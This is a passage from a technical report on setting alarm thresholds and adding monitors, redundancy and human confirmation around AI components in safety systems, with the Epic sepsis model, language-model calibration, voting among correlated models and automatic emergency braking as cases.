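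The missile-warning system that decides every 10 seconds would collect 999,999 scores in 116 days. That is enough scores, but they may include only one season, and neighbouring scores are nearly copies of each other. To limit false alarms to one in ten years, the system would need ten years of scores. In general, the records must cover about the average time the owner wants between false alarms.

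#### What the method guarantees

The guarantee requires the past and future non-events to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally probable. Independent cases from an unchanging source meet this condition. The probability that a new non-event sets off an alarm is then at most *a*, averaged over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, but it may be higher than *a* for the set she has.

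In the example with 999 independent non-events, the threshold's false-alarm probability would lie between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent for 95 percent of calibration sets. With 999,999 non-events and a target of one in a million, the actual probability has a 37 percent chance of being above the target and a 5 percent chance of being more than three times the target. An engineer who wants to be 95 percent sure of meeting the target needs about 3 million non-events and must use the highest score as the threshold.

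The guarantee also holds only on average across all kinds of non-event. Tuttle and colleagues used a fixed threshold that gave false alarms in 12 percent of stays without sepsis, but the rate was less than 1 percent for patients under 34 and 32 percent for those over 69. A conformal threshold could meet its guarantee and still have false alarm rates that differ this much between age groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group would fix this, but it would require enough non-events in each group.

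Scores from one patient resemble each other more than they resemble another patient's, so 480 scores from one stay are not 480 comparable cases. The engineer can instead set the threshold using the highest score from each past stay without sepsis, and the guarantee then covers whole stays.

Finally, the guarantee does not limit misses. If the detector separates events poorly from non-events, it may miss almost every event at a threshold that meets the false-alarm limit.

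#### When conditions change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and it multiplies the false-alarm probability most when that probability was set very low. Suppose the scores of non-events follow a bell curve, and a new camera or a change of season raises them all by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for a false-alarm probability of 1 percent would now give 3.4 percent, and one set for one in a million would give more than ten in a million.

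Engineers can recalculate the threshold regularly from recent non-events, but any real events that went unnoticed in that data will push the threshold up. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed raising the threshold after each false alarm and lowering it slightly after each non-event that causes no alarm. This keeps the long-run share of false alarms close to the target even as conditions change. But the threshold rises only after a false alarm has happened and someone has established that it was false. The method could suit a hospital with dozens of alerts a day, but hardly a missile-warning system whose target is one false alarm in ten years.

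### Letting the model pass on uncertain cases

Instead of choosing between an alarm and silence, a detector can abstain, which means passing the case to a person or another test. Suppose a review costs *R* and always gives the right answer. With a calibrated probability *p*, a review is the cheapest choice when:

*R* / C_miss < *p* < 1 − *R* / C_FA

Suppose the loss is 1,000 for a miss, 100 for a false alarm and 5 for a review. The system should then send a case for review when the probability that the event is real is between 0.5 and 95 percent. Below that range it should raise no alarm, and above that range it should sound the alarm without a review. The range is wide because the loss from a review is small in this example. If that loss were 50, the range would shrink to between 5 and 50 percent.

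The workload depends on how many cases the alarm flags. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 on Epic's scale caught 82 percent of sepsis cases and flagged 21 percent of all visits. That would have been about 250 visits a day across the nine hospitals, fewer than 30 of them involving sepsis. If each check took a nurse ten minutes, the checks would take about 42 hours of staff time a day. A hospital without enough staff would have to raise the threshold and miss more cases, or let a queue build up while patients got sicker.

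Abstention also makes the model look more accurate, since the cases it still decides are easier. A fair evaluation has to include the errors people make on the cases passed to them and the delay their review adds. The system needs a rule for cases that nobody reviews in time.

A more basic limitation is that a model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may be unable to distinguish an unfamiliar object from a familiar one. The score would then give no reason to abstain. Catching such errors requires separate checks on the model.

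Some systems can respond to uncertainty with a mild action instead of a review. The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car can slow down and check the object again from closer range, which delays the trip by a few seconds if the object is a plastic bag.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers had adequately evaluated it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

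| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model flagged 18 percent of the stays but caught only 33 percent of the sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were true. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find each one.

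Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would use a higher one with fewer false alarms. It also argued that the model would probably have helped the 183 patients. Both points are reasonable, but a higher threshold would have caught even fewer cases than the 33 percent caught at the lower one. Changing the threshold also can't improve the AUROC, which was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests.

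Much of that difference came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores made after the clinician intervened. Epic's first model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such an alert may be correct, but it is a nuisance alarm because the doctor is already acting.

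A later Michigan study tested this directly. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before any tests or treatment for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.47 for this restricted evaluation, compared with 0.62 for the usual one.

#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model that used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and that hospitals could train on their own patients' data. In an early independent test in one emergency department, Currey and Tarabichi (2025) found an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old model.

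In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold | False-alarm probability | Alerts that are true |
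|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the old one at every site. At Michigan, it had the same 17 percent false-alarm probability as the old model had in the 2021 study, but it caught 60 percent of sepsis cases instead of 33 percent. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is approximate. The new model was still useful when the researchers counted only alerts that came before a clinician showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

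The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have had far more false alarms with Michigan's 14. The model did worst at the two health systems that contributed only large academic hospitals, whose patients were more complex and stayed longer. An earlier nine-hospital study of the model's first version found the same pattern. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, one possible explanation is that sepsis is hard to distinguish from other illness in very sick patients. A higher base rate of sepsis should increase the share of alerts that are true, but here it came with patients in whom sepsis was harder to identify.

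The results also exclude 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. A hospital that follows this advice gets no usable warning for these patients before sepsis begins.

The definition of sepsis also changes which alerts count as false. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that 11.4 percent of alerts were true under Sepsis-3 with a threshold of 9. The figure was 6.8 percent under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 5.9 percent under the one used for public health surveillance, though the three figures were not all measured at the same threshold. No threshold made more than half the alerts true. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, so the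 second model may still benefit somewhat from doctors' suspicions.

These improvements have not reached every hospital. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a later review that combined 22 studies of Epic's tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That objection is fair for hospitals that have upgraded.

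Better detection doesn't necessarily save lives. One before-and-after study found fewer sepsis deaths after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version, but Dutta and colleagues consider the study prone to bias because staff may have started to diagnose milder cases. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a competing system from Johns Hopkins University in May 2026. The system's developers claim it reduced deaths by nearly 20 percent, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). A hospital choosing between such systems should compare false alerts per nurse as well as deaths.

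### Language models

A language model that sorts patients' messages or incident reports by urgency also needs a confidence score to decide when to abstain. Engineers can use the probability it assigns to the word "urgent", ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, or run it several times and count how often it gives the same answer. These methods can produce very different scores for the same case.

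Training a model to be a helpful assistant can damage its calibration. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model's expected calibration error on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it. In medicine, a model's stated confidence is also a weak guide to whether its answer is right. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 1,965 clinical exam questions and asked how confident they were. GPT-4o was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its stated confidence was on average only about 5 percentage points higher when it was right. A confidence threshold would therefore have rejected many correct answers and accepted many wrong ones.

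Some developers have trained models to abstain more often. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The second model made about a third as many errors but left more than half the questions for someone else to answer. It was wrong on slightly more than half of those it did answer. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no answer or lacked necessary information, and found that training for step-by-step reasoning made the models worse at declining to answer by 24 percent on average.

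Exam questions and factual quizzes differ from real triage, where patients leave things out and most cases are not urgent. Newer models have also replaced the ones in these studies, and the newer models' calibration may be better or worse. An engineer therefore has to measure calibration and abstention on recent local cases, using the model and instructions that the system will use. If the supplier replaces the model, the old threshold may no longer limit false alarms, even if the incoming messages have not changed. Before the new version handles live cases, the engineer should run it on stored ones and reset the threshold.

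## Adding monitors and redundancy around an AI component

Moving the threshold does not help when a model is wrong with high confidence, so engineers often add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the model during operation and can overrule or disconnect it. For example, if a learned model steers a delivery robot, a small conventional program can compare each steering command with a map and a speed limit. The robot executes the commands that pass. When a command fails, the program hands control to a simple fallback controller that brakes the robot to a standstill.

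This design is attractive because only the monitor, the switch and the fallback have to be dependable, and all three can be short conventional programs. But the monitor has to detect the problem while the fallback can still work, and it must not share the model's errors. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, warns that a single sensing or timing failure can defeat both the fallback and the check on a command. If the delivery robot's satellite receiver gives the wrong position, for example, the model and the monitor will both use it.

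### Kinds of monitor

A physical plausibility check rejects outputs that cannot be true. For example, a monitor can discard a detected pedestrian who appears to move at 60 kilometres an hour. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) suggests a similar check for an AI system that controls a power grid: the energy leaving a point in the network must not exceed the energy entering it plus what was stored there. These checks need little computation and are easy to verify, but the speed check would miss a falsely detected pedestrian who appears to stand still.

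Other monitors look for unfamiliar input. A common design is a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal data. It reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, and a large error sets off the alarm. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) describes one such monitor, INDRA, which checks a car's internal network for signs of an attack. It detected more than 80 percent of many kinds of attack, with a false-alarm rate under 1 percent. If such a monitor made one decision a second, a rate of 1 percent would mean 36 false alarms an hour. The monitor is also a learned component, and unfamiliar input is not always a problem, since a pedestrian detector may work well in its first snowfall.

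A consistency monitor compares successive outputs and flags implausible changes, such as a lorry 20 metres ahead vanishing from one frame to the next. It catches flickering errors but not lasting ones, such as a shadow that looks like a person in every frame as the car approaches.

Designers can also write down exact rules and have software turn them into a monitor. Yang and Wang use signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time. One of their examples is:

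G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some moment in the next 0.1 seconds". The rule requires that whenever the model detects a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. An engineer can prove that the monitor applies this rule correctly, but the proof doesn't show that the rule itself is right.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for each monitored condition, the assumption being checked, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. It also lists ways monitors fail, including stale information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts.

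### A test on simulated pedestrians

Yang and Wang tested a rule-based monitor, which they call FAME, on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector's confidence to exceed 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames for anything it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios with clear visibility and 100 difficult ones with varying rain, fog and glare, and pedestrians partly hidden behind street furniture.

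The detector failed in 31 of the difficult runs without any sign of trouble. The monitor flagged 29 of these failures, or 93.5 percent. In one flagged run, glare made the detector lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. With only 31 failures, the monitor's true detection rate could plausibly be from 79 to 99 percent.

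The monitor gave no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent of runs. If a run lasted a minute, that rate would mean about two false alarms per hour of driving. They give no false-alarm rate for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector did not fail, although one would expect most false alarms in bad weather.

Yang and Wang also defined a failure using the same rule that the monitor checks, so the 93.5 percent is little evidence that the rule separates dangerous situations from harmless ones. In one of the failures they describe, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but the detector never lost the pedestrian completely. If the car had made an emergency stop, its passengers might well have called that a false alarm.

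This rule also doesn't protect against false braking. If the detector steadily mistakes a shadow for a person with a confidence of 0.95, the detection satisfies the rule. If the detector briefly reports a pedestrian who isn't there and then drops the detection, the monitor may treat the disappearance like the one in the glare and stop the car.

Yang and Wang propose fixing the statue error with a new rule that the detector must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. The simulator has a record of which objects are real pedestrians, but a car on the road does not, so it would need independent evidence, perhaps from a thermal camera.

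### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor's false alarm becomes an erroneous trigger when it starts the fallback. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether monitors were still worth having on simulated robot arms. Two learned models moved objects by following camera images and written instructions. The researchers saved the simulation at short intervals and restarted it 128,340 times to compare letting the model continue against switching to a scripted recovery. They calculated the penalty for a third response, stopping and restarting the task.

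For that response, they derived the false-alarm rate at which a monitor stops being worthwhile. In simplified form:

*f*\* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *S* / *K*

Here *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *S* is the average saving per failed attempt from stopping it early, and *K* is the loss from interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded. One model failed in 13.7 percent of attempts, which makes *p* / (1 − *p*) about 0.159. With the loss from one reset as the unit, *S* was about 0.079 and *K* about 1.24, so the monitor could raise false alarms in only 1.0 percent of successful attempts before its losses outweighed its savings.

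One monitor for a robot arm measured how long it had been since the arm last made progress. Its threshold was set for 5 percent false alarms, but it gave 7.25 percent on new attempts. It raised the number of resets per completed task from 0.30 to 0.38, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would have helped only if its false alarm rate stayed below 2.0 to 3.3 percent, depending on the model and on when the false alarms occurred. A more complex monitor, which used the model's internal signals, was also set for 5 percent but gave 26.5 percent on unseen tasks. Distribution shift evidently affects monitors as well as the models they monitor.

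When an alarm started the milder scripted recovery instead of a reset, the overhead fell by a factor of 3 to 13, though no monitor clearly beat doing nothing on the two main tests. These results come from failures that only wasted time. If a failure could injure someone, *S* would be much larger, and so would the tolerable false-alarm rate.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports a more favourable result for preventing unsafe movements. Without a monitor, a robot arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs with a fault. With a monitor whose alarm locked the arm's brakes, that number fell to 19, and the monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. *Dual Stress* (2026) reports that braking at the alarm prevented 82 of 85 simulated collisions. However, the same braking had not yet been tested at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how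 much the alarm's timing contributed.

#### A fallback that can do harm

Braking is a poor fallback if stopping is dangerous. A humanoid robot falls over if its power is cut, so its emergency stop has to move it into a stable standing position. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency stops from many moments in a robot's normal movement. They used the results to train a network that predicts whether a stop would succeed, then tried the network on a real robot.

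The system can use the network's prediction to delay a stop that would cause a fall, or to start one while the robot can still stop safely. But if the network wrongly predicts that a stop will succeed, a false alarm could make a healthy robot fall. If it wrongly predicts that the robot is about to lose the ability to stop safely, the system will interrupt the robot's work unnecessarily.

Yang and Wang list less drastic fallbacks, such as switching to a simpler backup controller. A car could also slow down, leave more distance and alert the driver. These responses reduce the harm from a false alarm, but they may be too weak when the alarm is real.

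### Several AI models as redundant channels

Instead of building a monitor, a designer could run three AI models and act only if at least two agree, as in the two-out-of-three (2oo3) arrangement for pressure transmitters. Suppose each model reports a pedestrian in 1 percent of images that contain none. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two models give a false alarm on the same image is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent, which is 97 percent lower than for a single model.

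A simple way to include shared errors resembles the beta factor for sensors. With probability *ρ*, all three models give the same answer, right or wrong. Otherwise they err independently. For an individual error probability *q*, the majority is wrong with probability:

*ρ* × *q* + (1 − *ρ*) × (3*q*² − 2*q*³)

In this model, *ρ* is also the correlation between any two models' errors.

| Arrangement | False alarms per 100,000 empty images | Misses per 100,000 pedestrians |
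|---|---|---|
| One model | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Three models, independent errors | 30 | 725 |
| Three models, correlation 0.1 | 127 | 1,150 |
| Three models, correlation 0.3 | 321 | 2,010 |
| Three models, correlation 0.6 | 612 | 3,290 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the vote removes only 39 percent of false alarms. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a standard formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), to convert *n* votes with correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent votes. Three models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

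#### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of several hundred models. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, along with 20 models' ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
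|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The models' errors on the 1,800 résumé and job pairs were also correlated. Models from the same company tended to agree more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing three mediocre models with three excellent ones should therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike across the three models.

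Kim and colleagues' percentages measure how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer, which is not the *ρ* in the formula. This measure is useful when there are several wrong answers to choose from, but an alarm has only two possible outputs, so two wrong models always agree. The reliability of a vote on alarms depends on how often the models are wrong at the same time.

Later studies mostly confirm that voting among models improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least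 one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting did not reliably identify it.

Choosing redundant models from different suppliers may not reduce shared errors much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among 15 small models asked to estimate quantities, and errors were not noticeably more alike within model families than between them.

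Programs written by language models also don't fail independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to 12 models. Voting among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when the same model wrote all three.

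In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-defence experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On average, a single program failed on 387 of a million test cases and a three-program vote failed on 131, a threefold improvement compared with 19-fold for the students' programs in the original experiment. The researchers still consider the method useful because many combinations of programs never failed in the tests. They traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

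#### What makes the errors differ

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested different kinds of diversity on images from a driving simulator. It counted both missed objects and false detections as errors.

| Arrangement | Detections that every version got wrong | Detections that every version got right |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 19.4% | 80.6% |
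| Two similar models | 14.5% | 76.8% |
| Two models of different design | 7.8% | 72.9% |
| One model, three cameras | 13.3% | 73.9% |
| Three models of different design | 6.8% | 70.0% |

Combining different designs helped much more than adding a second model of the same family, but a third design brought little further improvement. No vote can correct an error that every version makes, so even the best voting rule would leave at least 6.8 percent of detections wrong in the last arrangement. Practical rules do worse because they also get some cases wrong when only one version is right.

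The three cameras were only 30 centimetres apart and all recorded visible light, so fog or glare would affect them together. Radar would give more independent evidence. A painted figure on a wall may look like a pedestrian to every camera, but it does not produce a separate radar echo in front of the wall. Radar has its own false detections, for example from metal road plates, but a camera can usually recognise those. Requiring both radar and cameras to detect a pedestrian would cause more misses, since pedestrians reflect radar weakly.

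Training models on different data helps only if the datasets have different gaps. Three models trained on separate samples of the same summer photographs may all fail in snow. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests combining different methods, such as a neural network, a decision tree and a set of written rules. It also recommends groups of similar networks trained on slightly different data, on the grounds that their errors are independent, but the measurements above make that assumption doubtful. A non-learned method is probably the better choice where one exists, even if it is less accurate on its own, because it need not fail where the training data has gaps.

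### What the standards require

The traditional standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, covers hardware faults and conventional software errors. It grades hazards from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest) by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reports that false triggers such as unintended airbag deployment can be graded ASIL D, and some kinds of unintended braking can be graded ASIL C.

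ISO 26262 was not designed for a learned detector that causes the same braking without any fault, so engineers also turn to other documents.

| Document | Main purpose | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Finding and reducing hazards from the limits of a vehicle function that has no fault | The amount of remaining risk to accept |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Managing the risks of AI in road vehicles, including unfamiliar inputs | The error rate for a particular detector |
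| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | A safety case for an autonomous product, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence | The numerical pass mark |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Guidance on AI and functional safety in any industry | Binding requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (in preparation) | Requirements, guidance and examples to follow TR 5469 | Not settled before publication |

Abbaspour and colleagues describe a hazard that the older approach can underrate. A car lets the driver take both hands off the wheel only on suitable roads, and a learned component decides whether the road qualifies. If it wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go when the car needs steering. Their ISO 26262 analysis assigned no ASIL grade because the driver remains responsible, but an ISO 21448 analysis of the same feature found a hazard that could cause severe injuries.

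ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is the broadest of these documents. It distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. The certification company Nemko notes that the report offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

TS 22440 is supposed to add those requirements, but apparently none of its three parts had been published by October 2026. The German standards body DIN still lists the first part as a project in its entry, *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. A manufacturer that wants to put a learned model in a safety function this year therefore has to justify much of the design on its own.

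### Whether AI belongs in a safety function

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels. One argument for keeping learned components out of safety functions altogether is that these functions handle rare emergencies, which are scarce in training data, and nobody can inspect a large network to find the resulting gaps. Ranjbar and colleagues add that a wrong prediction can itself cause the hazard. Monitors and voting among redundant components reduce these problems, but engineers struggle to prove by how much.

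Defenders of AI argue that a learned component is acceptable in a bounded role, where a conventional safety function limits the harm it can do. This matches the second use described in TR 5469. The argument is strong when the limit is easy to check. For example, a monitor can stop a robot from entering a forbidden area without any information about why the model steered it there. The argument is weaker when checking the output is as hard as producing it. To check whether a camera model has correctly detected a pedestrian, a monitor has to solve much of the same problem.

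Adding a monitor does not remove every requirement on the model. Yang and Wang suggest pairing a hard-to-verify model in an ASIL D function with an ASIL B monitor. ISO 26262 allows a designer to split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts that each meet ASIL B, but the model would then have to meet ASIL B too. If the model cannot meet any ASIL, the monitor has to meet ASIL D by itself.

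The right boundary also depends on which error is worse. Some designers let an AI component request a protective action but never block one. The component then cannot cause a miss that the conventional system would have avoided, but every false request becomes an erroneous trigger, as with a second transmitter in a 1oo2 arrangement. False requests may be acceptable if they only slow a warehouse robot. In the plant with 200 safety functions, one false shutdown request a year would be 400 times the rate allowed for a single function.

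Letting the AI component block actions could prevent many false triggers, but one confident error could also block a necessary shutdown. A car designer can compromise by letting the camera model brake gently on its own and requiring radar confirmation for full braking. Half a second of mistaken braking at 2 metres per second squared slows the car by 1 metre per second, compared with 4 metres per second at full braking of 8 metres per second squared. The drawback is that the car brakes only gently for a real pedestrian whom the radar fails to detect.

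## Deciding what a person must confirm before the system acts

A car can wait for its radar to confirm what its camera has detected, and other systems can wait for a person to do so. The designer can require a person to approve an action before the system takes it, or let the system act unless a person vetoes the action. Either method prevents false triggers only if the person can recognise a false alarm in time.

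### Weighing a review against the delay

The choice depends on how much time there is, whether the action can be undone, how much harm each error does, and whether the reviewer has evidence that the machine lacks. An extension of the cost rule combines these factors. As before, *p* is the probability that the event is real, C_FA is the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_miss is the cost of a miss. Suppose a reviewer rejects a share *r* of false alarms and wrongly rejects a share *w* of true ones, and let *D* be the harm from responding late to a real event. If the reviewer's own time costs little, a review is better than acting at once when:

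(1 − *p*) × *r* × C_FA > *p* × (*w* × C_miss + (1 − *w*) × *D*)

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents by stopping false alarms, and the right side is the harm that results when the reviewer dismisses a real event or delays the response to it.

Suppose 1 percent of a camera system's gun alerts are true. Suppose also that sending armed police to a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, missing a gunman does 1,000, and a 30-second delay in responding to one does 20. A reviewer who rejects 95 percent of false alerts and 2 percent of true ones prevents an average of 0.94 units of harm per alert and causes 0.40, so the review is worthwhile. If the reviewer rejected only 30 percent of false alerts, the review would prevent 0.30 units, less than it causes, and it would be better to send police immediately.

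If a delay is as harmful as a miss (*D* = C_miss), a review is never the best choice. The system should act immediately when the event is likely enough to justify acting, and otherwise staying silent does no more harm than asking for a review.

| Action | Time to decide | Can it be undone? | What a reviewer could add | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Under 2 seconds | Usually, unless another car hits from behind | Almost nothing in time | Automatic, with a driver override |
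| Refinery shutdown | Seconds to minutes | Yes, at a cost | Little | Automatic shutdown, but a person approves the restart |
| Firing at an aircraft | About a minute | No | Flight plans and other radars | Confirmation from separate evidence |
| Sending armed police | Minutes | Only partly | A close look at the image, or a call to the school | Confirmation before dispatch |
| Fraud penalty | Weeks | Only partly, and late | The accused person's account | A person decides after hearing both sides |
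| Nuclear retaliation | Minutes, or longer if forces can survive an attack | No | Other sensors and the political situation | Leaders decide, with time to check |

### Automatic emergency braking

A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop at full braking of 8 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h it covers that distance in 1.7 seconds, so braking alone can avoid a stationary obstacle only if it starts at least 1.7 seconds before the car would otherwise hit it. If the driver had to confirm the braking at that point and took 1.5 seconds to do so, the car would hit the obstacle at about 93 km/h.

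The car could ask the driver to confirm earlier, but many drivers would still be planning to brake or steer. A driver can still swerve around an obstacle about a second before impact, so even if the car brakes at the last possible moment, it can feel like a false alarm to someone who was about to change lanes.

Crash records suggest that automatic braking prevents more rear-end crashes than a warning that leaves the decision to the driver. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found that cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27 percent less often than cars with neither system. Cars that also braked automatically did so 50 percent less often.

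#### Investigations into false braking

In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking while driver assistance was in use. That is about one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but a poor measure of the false-braking rate, because most drivers probably never report a single false braking to the regulator.

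NHTSA opened a similar investigation of Honda's emergency braking that month and expanded it in 2024 to nearly 3 million vehicles, after dozens of reports of crashes. Honda suggested that some drivers who complained did not understand the system's limitations. This may be true, but a driver can still be hit from behind when the system works as designed.

Ordinary software faults can also cause false braking. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after an update caused a communication failure between two onboard chips, which could produce false collision warnings or unexpected braking.

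#### The US rule

NHTSA's 2024 rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian.

The rule includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which can produce a strong radar echo. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if its system adds more than 0.25 g of braking, about a quarter of the force of an emergency stop. NHTSA acknowledged that these tests set only a baseline. A car could pass both and still brake for shadows, bridges or lorries in the next lane.

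Carmakers object that stopping from 62 mph without contact would require cars to brake earlier than a normal driver would expect, causing more rear-end collisions. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, which put both the deadline and the requirements in doubt. The objection is somewhat persuasive, since a car that brakes earlier has weaker evidence that a crash is coming, but the carmakers have an obvious interest in a cheaper standard.

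A person who cannot confirm an action in advance may still be able to stop it. United Nations Regulation 152, which many other countries use, requires that the driver be able to interrupt emergency braking, for example by pressing hard on the accelerator. An override helps if false braking lasts several seconds, but a surprised driver may need most of that time to react.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

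During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks aircraft and missiles, a computer that classifies them, and launchers for interceptor missiles. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by advisers to the US defence secretary, says that the batteries' operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

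#### The British Tornado

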